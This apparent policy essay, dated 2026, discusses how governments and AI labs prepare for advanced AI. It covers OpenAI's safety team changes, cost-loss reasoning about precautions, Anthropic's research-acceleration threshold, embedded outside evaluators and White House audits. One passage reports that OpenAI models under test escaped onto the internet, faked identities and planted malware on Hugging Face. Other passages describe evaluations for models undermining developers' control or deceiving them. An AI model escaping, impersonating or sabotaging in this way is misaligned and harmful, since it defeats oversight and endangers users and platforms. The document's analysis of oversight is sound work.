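| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm |

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the cost of a given AI ability would fall about 47-fold in those 18 months.

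It is hard to say how much harm the lack of a law has caused. None of the three proposals would have helped a school write its rules in 2022 or removed the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography. Requiring approval before release wouldn't have covered that work either, because both companies used models they had not released. Evaluators inside the companies might have learned of the weaknesses sooner, though both companies say they told the government promptly. A law would matter more if a company found something dangerous and wanted to keep it secret.

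### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI had a Preparedness team to work out whether its models could cause catastrophes and how to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

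Engadget apologised for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which says the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. But TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. The disagreement is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as one team.

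There is a respectable case for placing experts with the engineers instead of in a central team. TNW points out that experts who sit with the engineers may understand a model better, and that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. But without a central team, nobody may see how the risks combine. TNW describes how OpenAI's models, while under test, escaped onto the internet, faked identities and planted malicious software on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That is a cybersecurity problem as well as a failure of testing and of control over the models.

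OpenAI could still hold back a model after the team's reported closure. In early August it slowed its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached a threshold that OpenAI calls critical. In September it said it would soon release a model called Astra widely but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

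OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was less impressive. TNW reports that the models' activity went on for months before anyone caught it, and the company later admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

Earlier teams show why a team's resources matter as well as its name. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its available computing power to a team called Superalignment, which would work on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got the computing power and that OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. TNW says the company later dissolved a team that studied readiness for human-level AI. Miles Brundage, who had led that team, wrote on leaving in 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. In early 2026 the company also broke up a seven-person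 team that promoted its mission of benefiting humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

### Did disbelief cause the delays?

None of the four cases clearly shows that disbelief delayed action. To show that, a case would need someone who had a chance to act, passed it up because they doubted AI, and acted later than they otherwise would have.

Disbelief can't explain most of the delay in schools. By May 2023 any head teacher could try ChatGPT at home, yet fewer than one in ten institutions in UNESCO's survey had formal guidance. Doubt may have discouraged planning before November 2022, but most schools had probably never considered language models, let alone dismissed them.

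Organisations that took AI very seriously were also unprepared. The NSA is a central part of the alliance that gave the June warning, yet according to the government, it brought down some of its own systems while patching them. Anthropic and OpenAI knew more than anybody about what AI could do in mathematics, but until recently they had planned to leave their own encryption unchanged for years. Everyone at OpenAI already believed AI was powerful before its models attacked Hugging Face.

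Hairer's confidence that mathematics was safe is a better example of disbelief, but he based it on what he had seen language models do, not on the failed promises of the 1950s. It's also not clear that any university put off a decision because of views like his.

The president's "hoax" remark is the strongest candidate for a case where doubts about AI delayed preparation, because he made it after two public warnings and had the power to act on them. If it delayed anything, the visible delay was the 20 days before he announced the task force. He later objected to regulation because he feared falling behind China, but a president who took the danger seriously could have raised the same objection. A budget request or draft rule rejected explicitly because of doubts about AI would be much better evidence.

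## Preparing for an advance whose date is unknown

A government that believes the warnings about AI still has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and when. Weather forecasters face a similar decision when a storm is possible, and they use a simple rule to make it.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the event happened. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*, where *p* is the probability of the event. With it, the cost is *C* whether or not the event happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

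*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, an attack costs $600. So the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If the chance were always just above 10%, about nine in ten of his shouts would be false alarms, but he would still be saving the village money. The villagers in the fable stopped believing him after two or three false alarms.

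If a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as an alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm falls to a 1% chance of attack. It is then worth accepting up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf. One writer who worries about AI uses this ratio to argue that nobody should be ashamed of warning about a disaster that doesn't happen. People who warn of an unlikely disaster don't expect it to happen, and if they have judged the odds correctly, it usually won't.

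The rule still applies when nobody can predict the date. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, people who know only how often an event happens should either always take the precaution or never take it, whichever is cheaper. Most households treat fire this way, keeping a smoke detector running without any forecast.

The time a precaution takes to build also matters. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its old computers, and each year there is a 5% chance of an attack that would disable them. If the hospital starts now, it has a 14% chance of being hit before it finishes. If it waits a year, the chance rises to 19%. It therefore makes sense to start the slow precautions now and leave the quick ones until there is better evidence.

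### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a quarter of the loss, the event has to be four times as likely to justify it. In the hundred-to-one case, the threshold rises from 1% to 4%, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the shepherd hears no more than 24 false alarms for each real wolf. The same arithmetic applies to a precaution that has a one-in-four chance of suiting the danger when it arrives.

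People also have to know roughly how large the loss would be, and nobody has a reliable estimate for an AI that escapes human control. A precaution that costs $1 billion is worth taking at a probability of 1% if it averts a loss of $100 billion, and at 0.001% if it averts a loss of $100 trillion. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still disagree about the precaution because they value the loss differently. Treating human extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help, because that would justify every precaution with any chance of preventing it, even those that conflict with each other.

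The rule also minimises the average cost over many repetitions. Stephenson, who studies forecasts of severe events, worked out how much the total loss varies as well as its average. For rare disasters, the actual loss can be far from the average. With a 1% chance each year of losing $1,000, the average loss over ten years is $100, but about 90% of people lose nothing and the rest lose at least $1,000. An insurer can spread that risk over thousands of customers, but humanity has no one to insure it, which is a reason to spend somewhat more than the rule implies.

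A reader of the wolf argument pointed out that a wolf attack may be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours, who do the running. A twentieth false alarm would then still be worthwhile for him but not for them. AI researchers who ask taxpayers to fund precautions are in a similar position to the shepherd. Even if the public accepts their estimate of how likely a breakthrough is, they can't assume it will agree that the precautions are worthwhile.

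Finally, people may stop responding. Roulston and Smith's simplest model of this assumes that the share of villagers who respond equals the boy's threshold, so if he shouts at a 30% chance of a wolf, 30% of them come. It also assumes that every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. With the prices in the fable, the model gives these results:

| The boy shouts when the chance of a wolf is above | False alarms, as a share of shouts | Villagers who come | Average cost per night |
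|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | $276 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | $231 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | $199 |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | $254 |

If the villagers always came when the boy cried wolf, his best threshold for raising the alarm would be a 10% chance of a wolf, at a cost of only $57 a night. If false alarms make them lose patience, he should wait until a wolf is more likely than not. Roulston and Smith point out that Britain's weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high if people always respond but sensible if false alarms make them stop.

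The model gives only weak support for AI experts keeping quiet until they are nearly sure, because it assumes that a wolf turns up on half of all nights. When Roulston and Smith made strong evidence rare and the public very impatient, raising the threshold for warning reduced the average cost by less than 5%. People who respond only to near-certainty will miss most rare disasters whatever the forecaster does. In the experiments, false alarms also reduced people's responses much less than the model assumes.

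### Measures that are useful anyway

The easiest precautions to justify are those that help against several dangers at once. Suppose a hospital can pay $100,000 a year for tested backups that would save it $2 million in a serious computer failure. By the cost-loss rule, it should buy them if the yearly chance of a failure is above 5%. If ordinary criminals account for 4% and faulty updates for 3%, the backups are already worth buying, whatever the directors think about AI. The replacement cryptographic standards had a similar advantage, since planners had adopted them to guard against quantum computers.

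Such measures work best against familiar kinds of harm. Backups won't help much against an AI that deceives its developers, and hardly anyone would pay for research on that problem except to prepare for such an AI. If governments took only measures that everybody supports, they would neglect dangers specific to advanced AI.

### Commitments triggered by a capability

A company can also commit in advance to what it will do once AI reaches a measured level of capability, without predicting when that will happen. The commitment requires very little of the company until then, even if the level is decades away, and the company will already have a plan if AI reaches it within a month.

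Anthropic's safety policy contains a promise of this kind about AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to make two years' worth of progress in one, measured against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must look likely to speed up further.

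In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Its reasons were its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true because the report assessed a single model, while the filing described where the company's research was heading.

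The policy lets Anthropic act on expectations because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. In October the company warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it said this had already happened.

A threshold based on the overall pace of progress also gives a late warning because researchers' work must speed up much more than progress does. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work before overall progress doubles. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so if computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the work alone speeds up discovery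 by only the square root of two. On these assumptions, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to reach the threshold, and AI would have changed their jobs enormously by then. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed when the assessment appeared.

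Basing the decision on expectations makes it harder to check. Zinner notes that the filing omits the future models' names, their expected effect and when Anthropic expects them. METR has seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic would not let it publish them.

Anthropic's published reasoning has been weak before. In its February risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

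Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring. The company plans to record all critical work on AI development and to use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are trying to do what people want, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

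Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced that it had met the threshold. A company that has promised specific steps should have little left to evaluate at that point. Commitments triggered by a threshold are most useful when the policy specifies the action and someone outside the company can see the measurement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company followed its own safety rules. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see this secret material and publish their conclusions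 about it. Six people from METR now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as the company's own risk teams.

How much the public learns depends on what evaluators may publish. An earlier METR review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had weaker terms. These are some of the recent arrangements:

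| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Any information not already public |
| METR's new team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture |
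| Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and approved staff | Confidential information, and some of what staff tell the evaluators |

Anthropic could have blocked the October review but removed nothing from it, whereas it redacted heavily in November. The October reviewers had seen only a report, while the November team had seen research data that competitors would value. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be secret. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

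OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-like access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

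Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to work more closely with the organisations.

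*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under its terms, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definite finding.

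Gyges objects to the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banks is misleading because a bank can't dismiss its regulator's examiners. But METR published an uncomfortable finding about Anthropic's acceleration and said the company's public report had understated it. Evaluators without authority can still give regulators and the public information they would not otherwise have.

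### The White House audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the American government that they will hire outside auditors. The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

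The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with rules that someone else wrote, but until the new standards exist, an AI auditor can mostly check whether a company follows its own policies, so a company with weak policies could pass easily. The scope of an audit is also unsettled. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, but thinks they don't fulfil Altman's earlier promise.

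The accord covers companies that have no embedded evaluators, and its fixed dates make it easy to see which companies are late. Any further benefit will depend on how demanding the January standards are.

### Limits on the pace of progress

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies should control when advances happen, which evaluators and audits do not do. As TNW describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits would change over time. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

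OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing an agreed limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the reciprocal of their geometric mean, so a model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 has a perplexity of about 5.7. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum that models could not go below without proof of safeguards.

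Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling, now works at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That method can make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would slow progress towards powerful AI through better text prediction but not through reinforcement learning.

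His criticism is convincing about perplexity, but it doesn't refute the idea of a limit. Companies could use several measures together, including tests of long tasks and AI research. They would have to agree on how to weigh these measures, and each company would have an incentive to prefer the tests on which its own models scored lower.

Competition is the larger obstacle, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and may not slow the field much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will limit its pace only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Altman and Brockman, too, propose a joint agreement, so neither company has promised to slow down by itself.

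### The case against precaution

People who oppose precautions have better arguments than the failure of old forecasts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that "better safe than sorry" can't guide policy, because precautions carry risks too. Delaying a drug protects people from its side effects but harms those it would have cured.

Suppose slowing AI for a year would delay medicines that would have saved a million lives, but would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. The slowdown is worth it if that chance falls by 0.1 percentage points, which saves eight million lives on average, but not if it falls by 0.01 points, which saves 800,000. Nobody can currently measure a difference that small. The answer also depends on ethics, because someone who counts future generations would favour the slowdown far more often.

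The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that trying to anticipate every danger takes up money and knowledge that a society could use to cope with the dangers that actually come. He thought people mostly learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule against trying anything until it is known to be safe can leave them less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for resilience in AI policy.

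Wildavsky's argument is strongest when mistakes are small enough to survive and early enough to learn from. Schools could recover from a bad year of homework, but a society could not learn much from permanently losing control of its most capable AI systems. His argument therefore supports trial and error for most uses of AI, but not for the few in which one failure could prevent any correction.

Preparing too early also has ordinary drawbacks. Rules for one kind of AI can become outdated before anyone needs them, as thresholds based on computing power soon did. An official who has spent a budget on the wrong danger may find it harder to get more funding. Companies can also use safety rules to keep out smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. These are reasons to prefer precautions that are easy to change, and to set a date for reviewing the others.

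### Warnings that keep their credibility

People who give warnings can make false alarms less damaging by stating probabilities. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who says only "yes" or "no" is implicitly guessing how much other people stand to lose. A forecaster who says "10%" lets listeners decide for themselves whether to act. A hospital that would lose a hundred times the cost of a precaution should then take it, while a shop that would lose five times the cost should not, and neither has reason to feel misled if nothing happens.

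Probabilities also allow other people to score a forecaster. In a common method, the Brier score, the scorer takes the difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people each make ten forecasts of disaster, and one disaster happens:

| Forecast each time | Brier score |
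|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.73 |

Many people would call the nine quiet outcomes false alarms, but the person who said 10% still scores better (0.09) than the person who never warned at all (0.10). The person who said 90% scores very badly, as an alarmist should. The gap between the first two is small, however, and telling a careful forecaster from a complacent one with any confidence would take many more forecasts.

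Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, so people who fear it have particular reason to make the short-term forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala recommend. They could forecast the length of the longest task AI will complete by next December, or when a company will let AI run research projects without supervision. People may be more willing to give warnings anonymously, but a forecaster needs at least a lasting pseudonym to build a track record.

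Warnings also lose credibility when people confuse what is possible now with what the forecaster expects now. METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold for accelerated research, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. A headline that the threshold "may already have been crossed" would be accurate, but many readers would think this meant it probably had been.

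Cotra's article carries a similar risk. Its subtitle makes only a conditional claim about a simple calculation: if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Critics will probably still count it as a failed prediction if there is no superintelligence by November 2027. A writer can make that harder by giving a date for checking and separate probabilities, such as a 5% chance that models already have a dangerous ability and a 30% chance that they will have it within a year. A hospital can use the first probability to decide what to do today and the second to decide what to start building.
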